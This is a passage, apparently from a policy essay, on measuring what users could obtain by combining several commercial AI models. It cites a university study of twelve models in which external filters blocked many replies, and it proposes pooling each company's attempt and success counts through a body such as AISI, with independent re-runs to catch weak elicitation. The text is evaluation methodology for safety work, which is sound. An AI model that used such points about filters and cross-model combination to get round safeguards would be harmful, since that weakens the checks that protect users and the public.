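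Universities and independent research groups can run tests that anyone can examine. Jin and colleagues, at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, put twelve commercial models from four families through the same procedure. They compared the models without combining their results, but the same data could show what a customer with access to all twelve could obtain. For one model, external filters blocked almost 79% of replies without an explicit refusal. A study of what ordinary customers can obtain should leave such filters on, but testing a model's underlying ability without them requires special access.

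Companies could also produce a pooled result without giving rivals access to their models. Calculating union coverage for separate attempts requires only each system's number of attempts and successes on each task. Each company could test its own models on a shared set of private tasks and send the counts to a body such as AISI or the Frontier Model Forum, which would combine them. A company might put little effort into elicitation to make its model look weaker, so an independent tester would have to repeat a sample of the runs. Separate counts also don't cover what happens when one model passes its work to another, which can be measured only by a tester with access to both models.
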